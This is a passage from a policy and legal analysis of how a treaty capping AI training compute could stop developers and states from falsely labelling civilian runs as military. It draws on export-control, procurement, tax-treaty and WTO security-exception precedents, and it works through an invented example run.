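The training records could expose a false split. Developers usually plan to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, towards the end of a run so that the model settles. If the developer had meant to finish on 28 March, the rate should have fallen before then. A high rate at the checkpoint, followed by more of the same data, would suggest that the engineers had expected to continue.

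This evidence isn't conclusive, because some developers hold the learning rate steady for most of a run and reduce it only in a short final phase. They can take a checkpoint, finish one copy for sale and continue training another. The developer could do this with the 28 March checkpoint, sell a lawful civilian model just below the limit, and cite that model as proof that the civilian project had ended. An inspector would then have to examine the data used in the second stage. If 99% of it were general text and computer code, the military description would be hard to defend under an "exclusively" test, although it might be acceptable under a looser one.

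The second stage could also run at a different site. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters and the checkpoint needs 16 bytes for each, to hold the parameter itself and the values that the training software tracks. The checkpoint would be 16 terabytes, and a 25-gigabit-per-second link could transfer it in about an hour and a half. A developer with enough chips at a military site could start the second stage there the same day.

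### Chips on military land

The American armed forces already offer base land to commercial data center companies. On 15 October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for five bases, with leases of up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Each project had to be worth more than $500 million and use at least 100 megawatts, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*.

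In March 2026, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army expected the first site to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and the second in 2029, but it still had to negotiate the leases.

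In late November the Army widened the program, offering land at nine more bases for power plants and commercial data centers, with proposals due by 18 January 2027, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The Army will not consider a data center without a power plant. The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension.

The sites would mix military and commercial work. The Army says the first two will increase the computing power available to its forces, and Task & Purpose describes them as centers the Army can use for AI and cloud computing. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that the developers may also sell spare computing power commercially. None of these accounts mentions a frontier training run. A tenant could use all its chips to run existing models for customers, which a training limit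 would not restrict.

Suppose the example developer rents chips on one of these bases. Its engineers, code, data and commercial plan are the same as they would be off the base, but an army owns the land and controls the gate. Under a rule that exempts runs "at a site under their control", the government would say that the run qualifies.

An inspector could reasonably answer that the armed forces control the land but the company controls the computation. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says that private companies will own, finance, build and operate the centers. The Air Force will receive cash or payment in kind, much like any other landlord. The government could strengthen its case by writing into the lease a right to direct the tenant's work, even if it never intended to use that right.

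The size of the projects is a practical obstacle. At the ratio of power to chips that Koopmanschap and Barten use, a 100-megawatt project could power about 100,000 H100-equivalents. They would take about 289 days to reach the 10^27 limit and more than two years to complete the example run. The developer would need about ten projects of the Air Force's minimum size, or a single very large project.

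The government could instead put a tenth of the chips on a base, connect them to commercial data centers and call the entire run military. For monitoring purposes, the If Anyone Builds It draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so it would count the chips on and off the base together. A military exemption would need a similar rule for deciding whether such a cluster is military or civilian. Without one, the government could argue that the chips on the base made the whole run military, and an inspector could argue that the chips in the commercial data centers made it civilian.

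Leases on this scale also create public records. The Army and Air Force advertised the land, and the Army Corps of Engineers reviews the environmental effects of its projects. Another state could learn who had rented a site and when, but not what the chips were computing.

A classified facility would hide more, because the government could restrict entry to people with security clearances and classify the program's documents. Inspectors might never see the plan, the data or the training logs. Scher and colleagues would allow large groups of chips only in monitored facilities and would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to them. A classified exemption would directly conflict with that requirement.

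The companies' models are already deployed on classified networks, but this does not show that anyone trains frontier models in secret. Moving the example run into a classified building would require secure space for about a gigawatt of computing, and every engineer on the run would need clearance. The building would hide what the chips were doing, but chip orders, loans and the December board minutes would still exist outside it. If the exemption depended only on classification, those records would not matter, because the government that wanted the run could classify the site.

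## Rules that fix a run's status before it starts

A developer can relabel a run during or after training only if the treaty lets the run's status change after training starts. Drafters can prevent this by requiring each state to register a run as civilian or military before the first training step, and by barring any later change to the entry that would excuse a breach. The draft clauses below are illustrations. The closest working precedents are American arms export and defense procurement rules, which also rely on records made early in a project.

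### What a state would register

> A state shall register as civilian or military any run that it expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP, at least 30 days before the run's first training step. A run that no state has registered as military is civilian.

In the example, the registration threshold is a tenth of the limit, so the register would already cover a modest run that its developer later decided to extend. The second sentence covers runs for which nobody files an entry. If the example developer started on 1 March without a military entry, its run would be civilian and would breach the treaty on 29 March, even if the ministry signed a contract in between.

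Drafters would have to define "first training step", because developers carry out many small experiments before a large run. They could define it as the first update to the parameters of the model the run will produce. The small experiments would then stay off the register, unless the developer kept a checkpoint from one and continued training it.

> The declaration shall name the developer, the operator, the sites and the owners of the chips. It shall state the start date, the maximum computation, and any earlier checkpoint the run will build on, with the computation already in that checkpoint. It shall identify the intended users and everyone entitled to a copy of the model. It shall list each source of money and its share of the cost, and every contract or order that supports a military status, with its date of signature. An official of the state and an officer of the developer shall sign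 the declaration.

These items cover the facts behind all four tests of a military run (use, purpose, money, and operator or site). An honest declaration for the example run would list the public among the intended users and show the ministry paying about 2.4% of the cost. That declaration alone would disqualify the run from an exemption for exclusively military runs. To get the exemption, a named official and a named company officer would have to sign a false declaration.

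The notice period gives other states time to ask questions. It would also have caused a small problem for the developer in the example, because the declaration would have been due on 30 January, two days before the ministry signed its contract. The ministry could have avoided this by signing a week earlier.

Drafters also have to decide who approves a military entry. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) advised California on how to design exemptions from AI rules. They write that a developer can attest that it qualifies, a third party can certify it, or a regulator can approve it. The clause above is closest to self-attestation, because the state that wants the run also registers it. Approval by an international body would be stronger, but a defense ministry would probably resist asking foreigners for permission to train a military model.

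### Later contracts and continued training

> No contract, amendment, order, payment, use or transfer after the first training step changes a run's status. A run includes all later training that starts from one of its checkpoints, regardless of who does it or where.

Under the first sentence, the ministry could still amend an old agreement on 20 March to buy the model or help pay for it, but the run would remain civilian. A developer that then wanted an exemption would have to abandon the run, register a new one and start again from untrained parameters. It would lose about 20 days of computation, worth about $960 million. With 30 days' notice, the new run would start on 19 April and finish in mid-July, about seven weeks later than planned. A developer that expected billions from the larger model might accept the loss and delay.

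The second sentence stops the developer from splitting a run into a civilian stage and a military one. If training after the example's 28 March checkpoint keeps the first stage's civilian status, the combined run crosses the limit after about 35 more hours.

This rule has a drawback for armed forces because it also restricts genuine military post-training. A civilian base model that used 9.5×10^26 FLOP leaves room for only another 5×10^25, or about 5% of the base model's computation. Light tuning would fit within that, but a more ambitious military version might not. Negotiators could add an allowance for registered military post-training of, say, a tenth of the base model's computation. The military stage in the split run would use more than 20 times that allowance.

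A developer might also avoid continuing from a checkpoint by training a new model on the old one's outputs, which is called distillation. Weil and colleagues advise that rules against specific risks may need to cover distilled and derivative models, since these can perform similarly with different amounts of computation. A drafter could require the declaration to name any model whose outputs make up a large part of the training data. Counting that model's computation towards the new run would be harder to justify, because developers often use existing models to prepare data for unrelated projects.

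Registers also need a way to correct mistakes. A state could fix a wrong address or a misspelled company name at any time, as long as the correction did not change the run's status or raise its maximum computation.

### Runs already under way

Some developers will be in the middle of training when a treaty takes effect. Suppose that happens on 20 March, when the example run has used 6.9×10^26 FLOP. If the treaty didn't count compute used before that date, the developer could lawfully continue to about 1.7×10^27 FLOP. If the treaty exempted every run that had already begun, the developer could finish the full 3×10^27 FLOP. Under that exemption, other developers could also start minimal runs the day before and extend them for years.

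> By the day this treaty enters into force, each state shall register every run under way. A state may register such a run as military only on the basis of documents that predate the treaty's opening for signature. Computation done before the treaty enters into force counts towards the limit, and a run already above the limit shall stop.

The example developer could then train until 29 March and keep the model it had at that point. Only training after the treaty takes effect can breach the clause, so it does not punish anyone for computation that was lawful at the time. The developer might still complain that it had planned and paid for a larger run under the old rules.

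The restriction on documents is meant to stop developers and ministries from writing contracts to fit the new rules in the months between signature and entry into force, when they would already know those rules. Negotiators could also settle the largest cases individually by listing the runs under way in an annex and setting how far each could continue, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships that each power would scrap.

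### Transferring a model without excusing its run

A treaty can fix a training run's status before it starts and still let armed forces use civilian models. It can allow a civilian model to be transferred to the military for future use without letting the transfer make an unlawful training run lawful after the fact.

> A state may transfer a lawfully trained civilian model to its armed forces at any time. No transfer changes the status of the run that produced a model or excuses a breach of the limit.

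American export rules similarly separate permission for future dealings from liability for past violations. Under the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a person who knowingly buys, sells, stores or services an unlawfully exported item also commits a violation. Someone who reports the original violation can ask the bureau for permission to deal with the item in future. If the bureau agrees, those dealings are lawful, but the person is "not absolved from liability" for the violations they reported.

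The bureau has a special rule for equipment that reached Libya illegally before the comprehensive US embargo ended on 29 April 2004. People can work with the less sensitive equipment without a licence if they report what they know about how it got there within 90 days of starting. Anyone who took part in the original illegal export must use the ordinary disclosure procedure instead.

To test the distinction on an emergency, suppose a cyberattack shuts down part of a country's power grid on 10 June 2030. The defense ministry urgently needs an advanced AI model to find and repair the flaws the attackers used.

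A company that has a civilian model trained with 9.5×10^26 FLOP can give the ministry access the same day. The ministry needs no exemption, because the treaty limits training and the model was trained lawfully. If the company is reluctant, the government can use any domestic powers it has to compel supply, again without changing the register.

The decision is harder if the best available model is the example developer's, which finished training on 26 May at three times the limit. A treaty that banned any use of the model would probably fail, because the government would use it anyway and would then have a strong reason to claim that the run had been military from the start. The treaty body could reduce that temptation by taking an approach like the Commerce Department's and letting the ministry use the model for a fixed period, while still treating the run as a breach and keeping any penalty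 for it.

Such permissions could encourage developers to build unlawful models and wait for a crisis. The Libyan exclusion suggests countering this by giving the permission to the ministry alone and barring the developer from selling the model or profiting from the emergency. The treaty body would also need to act within hours, and it would find it hard to refuse permission once the ministry had begun using the model.

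A third possibility is that no finished model is good enough, and the government wants a civilian run to continue past the limit. The emergency is then a much weaker reason to change the run's status. The example run needs another 58 days after it crosses the limit, so it cannot help with a blackout that engineers must fix this week. If the crisis lasts for months, the government has time to ask the other parties to approve more training in advance.

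That procedure could fail in a war between the parties, because the enemy might have a vote. The government could then wait out the treaty's notice period for withdrawal or continue the run in open breach. Registration would not prevent either, but it would keep the government from claiming it had made the wartime decision before training began.

### What a contract says about civilian use

Under American arms export rules, a few words in an early document can affect how an item is regulated. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply to items on the US Munitions List, while most other goods come under more flexible Commerce Department rules. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, paragraph (a)(7) of the list's Category XI, which covers military electronics, controls "developmental electronic equipment or systems" that the Defense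 Department funds through a contract or other authorization.

The notes to the paragraph exclude three kinds of equipment: equipment already in production, equipment the government has formally determined to be under the Commerce Department's rules, and equipment the funding contract identifies "as being developed for both civil and military applications". The same Pentagon-funded electronic prototype can therefore be a military item under one contract and fall outside the paragraph under another.

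When the State Department proposed this provision, three commenters objected that funding alone could place a system under arms controls. In its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014), the department replied that where funding does make an article subject to those controls, "this was precisely the intent". It added that the provision does not apply when the Pentagon administers a contract for another agency without contributing its own money.

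An exporter usually wants the words "both civil and military" in its contract because they help keep the product off the munitions list. A developer seeking a military exemption from a training limit would want to omit them. If a treaty copied the American rule, a Pentagon contract that didn't mention civilian use would make the example run military, even though the developer meant to sell the model to the public. A treaty should not treat that omission as proof that a run is military.

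The American rule also lacks protections that a treaty would need. The notes require a contract to identify both applications, but they don't require evidence that either is real, and they set no deadline for adding that language to the contract. The exclusion for equipment in production would be particularly harmful. A training run could count as military while the model was in development and lose that status once the model was ready to sell, which is when the developer would most want to lose it.

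Another note applies the paragraph only to contracts dated 1 July 2015 or later, a year after the State Department published the rule. The delay gave contractors time to adjust, but a company could also use it to sign a broad contract under the old rules. If a training treaty used contract dates in this way, one old agreement might cover many new runs, so using the date of the computation would be safer.

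Two parts of the American approach are worth copying. First, the civil-and-military wording does not release equipment that the munitions list names elsewhere, so a radar that meets a listed performance figure stays on the list whatever its contract says. Second, the State Department refused to define a type of custom chip as one made for a single customer, because a second customer's order could then have unintentionally removed the controls. A training treaty likewise needs to prevent a later buyer from changing a run's status.

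### Documents from the time of development

Many entries on the munitions list cover only items that are "specially designed", a term that eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* defines in two stages. The broad first stage includes any item whose development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance, as well as any part or software for use in or with a defense article.

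The second stage releases some parts and software. One ground for release is that the developer knew the product would be for use in both listed defense articles and unlisted goods. Another is that the developer created a general-purpose product without knowing of any particular item or type of item it would go into.

To rely on either ground, a company must have documents "contemporaneous with its development" that together prove the claim. Examples in the rule include concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts. The company also cannot protect itself by avoiding inconvenient facts, because knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an official can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts.

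In the example run, the earliest evidence would be the board's approval of a consumer model on 14 December 2029. The rule requires officials to consider the defense contract of 1 February together with the other documents, which would make it harder for the developer to rely on the contract alone. A treaty would have to reverse the burden of proof by counting a run as civilian unless early documents showed that it was military.

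The treaty would also need a stricter deadline because development can last for months or years. An amendment signed on 20 March would be contemporaneous with the development of a model that finished training in May. Registration solves this by accepting only documents that existed before the first training step.

A careful company can still tailor its documents to get the status it wants. An exporter can put civilian customers in an early marketing plan, even if it has little hope of selling to them. A developer that wanted a military label could do the reverse by delaying its consumer marketing plan until after training. The rule on willful avoidance helps against this, but an inspector would need evidence of what the developer's managers expected when they wrote those documents.

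### Who paid for development

In the Pentagon's procurement rules, known as DFARS, the clause *252.227-7013 Rights in Technical Data* (2025) bases the government's rights to a contractor's technical information mainly on who paid to develop the product that information describes.

| Who paid | How the company recorded the cost | What the government can usually do with the data |
|---|---|---|
| The company | As overhead, or outside any government contract | Use it internally, with narrow exceptions |
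| Both | Partly as above, partly as a direct charge to a government contract | Share it for government purposes for five years, then use it without limits |
| The government | Entirely as a direct charge to a government contract | Use and share it without limits |

The clause covers technical data, and a companion clause covers software. For new contracts, DoD has since combined the two into one clause. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* has directed contracting officers to use revised rules since 1 February 2026, with the same funding definitions. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) explains that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text may change again.

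The procedure resembles a register because a company must list the data it wants to restrict before the Pentagon awards the contract, and the contract includes that list as an attachment. The company can add items later only if it has new information or left them out by accident, and an accidental omission doesn't qualify if it would have materially affected the choice of contractor.

The definition of "developed" would also help against late claims. A product counts as developed once it exists and tests have shown that it will probably work. The example model met that standard once the developer had trained and tested it, so a ministry that first paid on 10 June would have bought a finished product, and its payment could not turn private development into government development.

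The money categories are easier to manipulate. A company has some influence over whether it charges a cost directly to a contract or records it as overhead, which it spreads across its business. Development recorded as overhead counts as privately funded under the rules, even though the government may help pay for it through the prices of other contracts. A commenter proposed treating overhead development costs above a threshold as mixed funding. The Pentagon rejected this as impracticable in the Federal Register (1995), the government's official journal, because it saw no fair way to estimate the threshold before awarding a contract and expected heavy accounting and audit work.

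The rule on fixed prices would create a larger loophole in a treaty. The clause excludes development costs above a fixed contract price when determining who paid. Suppose the ministry signs a fixed-price contract for the example model at $100 million, and the developer charges that amount to the contract and pays the other $4.1 billion itself. Read literally, the clause would exclude the $4.1 billion, so the government would count as having paid for everything.

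Contractors normally have a reason to avoid that result because of the rights it gives the government. A developer might accept it in return for permission to exceed the training limit, or might negotiate to keep its rights under an other transaction agreement. A treaty rule based on funding would therefore need to compare the ministry's payment with the full cost of the run, including the part the developer paid.

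### A false label on the first day

Registration stops a developer from waiting to see whether it needs an exemption, but does much less to stop one that decides to lie before training starts.

Suppose the ministry signs its contract in early January and registers the example run as military on 30 January. The contract lists the base model as a deliverable and does not mention civilian sales. The declaration lists the armed forces as the only users, and the developer delays its consumer marketing plan until the summer. The entry is on time, and the supporting documents predate the first training step. A tamper-evident register could later prove that nobody had changed the entry, but the entry would still be false.

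The Pentagon's data rules offer a partial safeguard. Under the revised text, listing a claim in a contract does not determine the parties' rights, and the government can review and challenge the claim later. A treaty could treat a military entry the same way, as a claim that binds the state making it but that other states can contest. To do so, those states would need tests of the run's real purpose that do not rely on documents written by the people seeking the exemption.

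Fixing the status early could even encourage false labels. A developer that cannot relabel a run later may ask its government to register every large run as military, in case one turns out to be worth taking past the limit. If a military label has no downside and the developer can still sell the model, it has little reason to register any of them as civilian.

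## Rules that test the real purpose of a run

A register would list the example run as military if its paperwork were in order. Suppose the state registers it that way on 30 January 2030, based on a contract signed earlier that month, while the developer still plans to sell the model to the public that summer. Other states need a rule that lets them use facts outside the declaration to reject the entry. A treaty could count every mixed-purpose run as civilian, refuse the exemption when avoiding the limit was a principal purpose of the military label, or require the state to show a plausible military need for a run of that size. The draft clauses below are illustrations.

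### When civilians will use the model

> A run is civilian if, at its first training step, the developer or the state expects any civilian user to receive the model, a copy of it, or a service that uses it. The developer's own civilian work counts as civilian use.

This draft applies the EU AI Act's rule for mixed-purpose products to the training run. The run's classification does not depend on who paid, who operated the chips or where they were. The example run is civilian because the developer expects to sell the model. The last sentence covers a developer that keeps the model off the market but uses it to write code for its lawful products. That use alone could make it worthwhile to relabel a run as military.

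Drafters would need to define "expects" as broadly as American arms export rules define knowledge, so that developers could not avoid the rule by not writing down their sales plans.

The hard part is proving what the developer expected. The right-hand column below is invented, like the run itself.

| Evidence | What would support a military status | What inspectors might find in the example |
|---|---|---|
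| Funding share | The ministry pays most of the full cost | $100 million of $4.2 billion, about 2.4% |
| Training data | Much of it is material for military tasks | The data the developer had prepared for its consumer model |
| Customers | Only armed forces have ordered or tested the model | Loan documents that forecast consumer sales |
| Release plans | No public launch, and chips only for military users | Chips reserved for a public launch in July |
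| Who holds the model | Only the ministry has the parameters | The developer keeps them, and the ministry connects through the cloud |

Training data is the weakest evidence in the table. A ministry that wanted a general-purpose model would also train it on general text and code, so ordinary data is consistent with either a military or a commercial purpose. The chips reserved for July are much harder to explain as defense use, because a model for 50,000 military analysts needs far fewer chips than one for hundreds of millions of consumers. A developer planning a summer launch would probably have to book those chips by the spring. Custody matters because a developer that keeps the parameters can start selling the model whenever it likes.

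Under this rule, a ministry with a genuine need would have to pay the full $4.2 billion for an over-limit model that no civilian may use, because it could not share the cost with a company that hoped to sell the model. Belfield's proposed national project would count as civilian from the start because it would have both public and private users. Armed forces also do some civilian work, such as treating soldiers' families or helping after floods, and negotiators could list small uses like these as exceptions. A general allowance for "incidental" civilian use would be riskier, because a developer might describe a profitable product as incidental to a very large military program.

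### Avoiding the limit as a principal purpose

A developer might hide its sales plans well enough that nobody could prove they existed. Under the next draft, inspectors would instead examine why the run was labeled military.

> A run loses its exemption if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the relevant facts, that one of the principal purposes of registering it as military was to avoid the training limit. It still keeps the exemption if the state establishes that exempting it is consistent with the exemption's purpose.

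The wording comes from tax law. Two countries often agree to reduce their taxes on income that crosses the border between them, and companies from elsewhere sometimes set up a subsidiary in one of the two just to claim the lower rate. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS* modifies many such treaties at once. (BEPS, or base erosion and profit shifting, means moving profits to places that tax them lightly.) Article 7 of the convention denies a treaty benefit if obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement, unless granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

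The words "one of" make the test strict. By 2021 every jurisdiction that had ratified the convention had adopted the test, according to the South Centre's *Combatting Tax Treaty Abuse* (2021), and taxpayers were asking whether it would still apply if they also had a genuine commercial reason. The wording allows the test to apply in that case. Similarly, the example developer could not save its exemption by pointing to a real military customer, because a run can have both a defense purpose and an avoidance purpose.

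Another paragraph of Article 7 suggests a way to separate the two. In countries that have adopted it, a tax authority can restore a benefit that the person would have received without the arrangement. For the example run, inspectors would consider what would have happened without the January contract. The developer's board had already approved the project in December, so the contract changed very little except the run's legal status, which is strong evidence that avoiding the limit was a principal purpose. A ministry that had planned and funded its own run of 3×10^27 FLOP before any developer became involved would have a much stronger case, since its run would have been military anyway.

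### What tax courts have done with purpose tests

A purpose test is awkward when the benefit is an exemption from a ban, because even a ministry planning a genuine military run above the limit must intend to obtain the exemption. If that intention were enough to fail the test, no run would qualify.

The English Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in April 2026. Burlington Loan Management, an Irish company, had bought a debt claim against the insolvent European arm of Lehman Brothers and reclaimed British tax on £90.8 million of interest. According to the Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*, the UK tax authority, HMRC, argued that obtaining the treaty exemption must have been a main purpose of the purchase, because the purchase would not have made economic sense without it. The court disagreed. It held that, for the exemption to be denied, a buyer must intend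 to obtain it in a way contrary to the treaty's object and purpose, according to *Treaty WHT exemption not main purpose of loan acquisition* (2026) by Simmons & Simmons, which represented Burlington. KPMG's *Treaty relief and purpose tests* cautions that the OECD test has since replaced the clause in this case, but notes that it raises similar questions.

For a training treaty, the ruling means that inspectors could not prove a pretext just by showing that the run was impossible without the exemption. They would have to compare the run with the exemption's purpose, so the treaty should state that purpose. If the stated purpose were "to meet military needs that lawful models cannot meet", a run that mainly served consumers would fall outside the exemption. If it were only to protect national defense, the developer's government could argue that a stronger domestic AI industry does that too.

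An Indian tribunal has also let a taxpayer pass a purpose test because of its real spending and investments. Tax officials had accused SC Lowy, a Luxembourg company, of existing to exploit the tax treaty between India and Luxembourg. Kluwer International Tax Blog's *Lowy* (2025) reports that the tribunal considered the company's expenses, including consultants, lawyers and office rent, and the substantial investments it still held, and found that obtaining the treaty benefit was not a principal purpose. Mondaq's *International Tax Update* concludes that tax authorities must meet "a significant evidentiary burden" to deny benefits.

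Evidence of real activity would be a poor guide to whether an AI training run is military. A civilian run relabelled as military involves billions of dollars of chips, electricity and salaries, just as a genuine military run does. The developer could also rent a secure building and obtain clearances for its engineers. These steps would make the pretext more expensive, which might deter a developer with little to gain, but they would not show that the run was military. Inspectors should ask how the project would have differed without the exemption, and give little weight to the amount of activity.

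The Indian case also exposes a drafting risk. The OECD text denies the benefit once the purpose is reasonably clear, unless someone establishes that granting it fits the treaty, so the taxpayer loses if nobody can prove the point either way. In the Kluwer International Tax Blog's account of SC Lowy, someone must instead establish that granting the benefit would *contradict* the treaty, so the taxpayer wins if nobody can. A training treaty should name the party that has the burden of proof, as the draft above does.

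Even a familiar clause can remain uncertain for decades. Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal Delivers Clarity* notes that the UK-Ireland tax treaty has contained a form of purpose test since 1976, fifty years before the Burlington ruling. It adds that taxpayers and officials can develop opposite practices under such tests. Negotiators could reduce this uncertainty by attaching worked examples to the AI treaty, perhaps including one like the example run.

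They could also copy two administrative practices. Canada's tax agency applies the test case by case but can examine a proposed transaction in advance, according to Argento's *Principal Purpose Test in the Multilateral Instrument* (2024). A treaty body could give a similar opinion during the 30 days between registration and the first training step. The second practice is to notify the public that the rule applies. Bloomberg Law's *India Ruling Reinforces Limits on Tax Agency's Treaty Actions* (2025) reports that in August 2025 an Indian court refused to let officials use the test against Ireland-based companies because the officials had not given public notice that they would apply it.

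The comparison with tax law fails on enforcement. A tax authority that suspects a pretext can withhold the lower rate and let the taxpayer sue. No foreign government has a comparable benefit to withhold from the example developer, which already has its chips and would have its model by the end of May.

### Why the armed forces need a model of this size

A run's purpose is hardest to prove when the state wants the run and helps hide the civilian plans for it. A treaty could instead require the state to justify the amount of computation.

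> A state that registers a run as military shall name the military task it needs the model for. It shall show that the task plausibly requires the declared computation and that no lawful model would suffice.

The example declaration would fail because it says only that the armed forces will use the model. The state would have to name a task, such as finding flaws in the software of a power grid, and explain why a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could not do it.

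*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives other states good reason to doubt such explanations. The two Berkeley researchers reject the belief that national security risk rises in proportion to the computation used to train large language models. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on chips modest enough to use in the field. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, was made to train a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They argue that the most consequential military systems are specialized ones that recognize targets, combine sensor readings or assess damage, because a cheap weapon that uses them can destroy a very expensive one.

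None of these systems would come near the example limit, so an army could build them without an exemption. If a state said it needed 3×10^27 FLOP for target recognition, other states could cite this evidence and ask what the extra computation was for.

Gupta and Reddie were criticizing American export policy, but their argument also weakens the case for measuring military danger by computation at all. They describe how "security" became a label for whatever threshold was convenient after Washington failed to define the harm it wanted to prevent. A treaty meant to stop AI-enabled weapons by limiting large training runs would have the same defect. A treaty against uncontrollable general-purpose models is less open to this criticism because small targeting models are not the danger it addresses.

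A defense ministry would reply that it wants the best general model available because its staff, besides aiming weapons, read documents in many languages, write software, plan supply routes and look for weaknesses in computer networks. The Pentagon's recent behavior supports this, since it replaced Claude on its classified systems with other general-purpose models. Gupta and Reddie themselves list finding flaws in large codebases among the capabilities that regulators should test, and a larger general model may well be better at that.

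But the Pentagon was choosing among models that companies had already built for the public. Its choice shows that armed forces want the strongest model available, but it is little evidence of whether they need one that no civilian developer may lawfully train. A preference for the best model would also justify a run of any size, since a larger run might always produce a better model.

The state could offer better evidence by testing smaller models. Gupta and Reddie propose judging systems by their measured performance on specific tasks, with the data, the conditions and the hardware all specified. A ministry could apply this to a series of lawful models. Suppose it has a set of software flaws like those its cyber command must find, and gets these invented results:

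- 10^25 FLOP: the model finds 40% of the flaws
- 10^26 FLOP: 55%
- 10^27 FLOP: 70%

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points. If the trend continues, the example run would produce a model that finds about 77%. If a ministry could show that it needed 75%, its claim would be plausible, but about 2.2×10^27 FLOP would be enough and the state would have to explain the extra compute. If the ministry needed only 70%, a lawful model would be enough. If it needed 90%, the example run would be too small to meet the need that supposedly justified it.

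Such forecasts are uncertain because performance on a particular task can jump or level off as models grow. Post-training may also raise a lawful model's score enough to remove the need for a larger run. The ministry could choose a target after seeing the results, so it should have to register the target beforehand and say where it came from.

A harder problem is that military need depends on what rivals have. If state B's armed forces already use a model trained with 3×10^27 FLOP, state A can plausibly say that its cyber defenses need one too. B can then cite A's new model to justify a larger run of its own. Negotiators could bar states from citing a rival's exempt runs as evidence of need, but governments that distrust each other would probably reject that. A need rule would therefore weaken with each run that qualified for the exemption.

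### Russia's claim to judge its own security

These rules achieve little if a state may decide for itself whether it has met them. Lawyers call an exception self-judging if the state that relies on it makes the final decision on whether it applies. The leading ruling on the subject came in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute that Ukraine brought against Russia.

Article XXI of the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action concerns nuclear materials or arms and military supplies, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". From 2014, Russia restricted the movement of Ukrainian goods across its territory. In January 2016, it began requiring trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus and carry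 identification seals, and in July it banned some goods from transit altogether.

According to the WTO panel report *Russia: Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Russia barely argued about trade law. It said that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that it alone could decide what its security interests were and what measures they required. It wanted the panel to record that Russia had invoked the security exception and go no further. The United States, a third party in the case, also thought the panel could make no findings, arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging how a state regards its own security.

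The panel rejected both positions. It read "which it considers" as letting members decide what is necessary, but held that a panel must determine objectively whether one of the three headings applies. The drafting records from the 1940s supported this reading, since the negotiators had wanted to give states some latitude while limiting abuse. A member therefore could not avoid all review of a measure by invoking Article XXI.

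The panel also held that states must use their remaining discretion in good faith. Its "glaring example" of bad faith is a member that escapes its trade commitments "simply by re-labelling trade interests" as essential security interests. A state that registered a consumer AI model as a defense project would be doing nearly the same thing. Under the panel's reading, good faith requires a state to describe its security interests well enough to show that they are real, and to choose measures that are at least plausible as a way to protect them.

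Russia still won. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014, citing other countries' sanctions on Russia and a UN General Assembly resolution that recognized an armed conflict. Russia had introduced all the measures during that emergency. It described its interests vaguely, but the panel considered the description "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict made those interests obvious. Restricting traffic across a border with a country in conflict was not implausible as a security measure, so the panel let Russia decide whether the restrictions were necessary.

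Ukraine had argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that they responded directly to the agreement taking effect, but called this "only a partial explanation" because the agreement was tied to the wider conflict. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) later tried to separate the security claims from the economic considerations behind the measures, which the panel's plausibility test does not require.

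A training treaty that relied on good faith and plausibility alone would probably let some pretexts through. In peacetime, the example state would have to give a fairly specific explanation, because the panel expects more detail the further a situation is from armed conflict. It could do so by citing foreign cyberattacks and promising the model to its cyber command, even if the developer's commercial plans had driven the whole project. In wartime, a much less specific explanation would be enough. The principal-purpose rule is stricter because a strong avoidance motive can defeat the exemption even when a real security interest also exists.

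The structure of Article XXI is still worth borrowing. The panel could review Russia's claim because the three headings stood outside the words "which it considers". If a treaty exempted any run a state "considers necessary for its defense", inspectors would have little to examine beyond good faith. Adding "provided that it has no civilian users and meets a stated military need" would give them two facts to check. Some governments have instead ruled out such review. A footnote in the US trade agreement with Peru obliges a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Similar wording in a training treaty would defeat all three rules.

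### Later rulings and the American response

WTO panels have used the same approach since, and some states have lost. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the two countries broke off relations. The panel accepted that stopping the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could be a security measure, but it rejected that justification for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a service that pirated the broadcaster's programs, because the failure had no plausible connection to the interests Saudi Arabia had named. Even under a loose plausibility test, a panel can therefore reject a claim that has little to do with security.

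The larger test involved the steel and aluminum tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The IELP Blog's *The Russia*, written on the day of the *Traffic in Transit* report, predicted that the United States would probably not comply if it lost. The author thought the United States faced an international emergency, given its military operations abroad, but would struggle to connect those operations to the tariffs.

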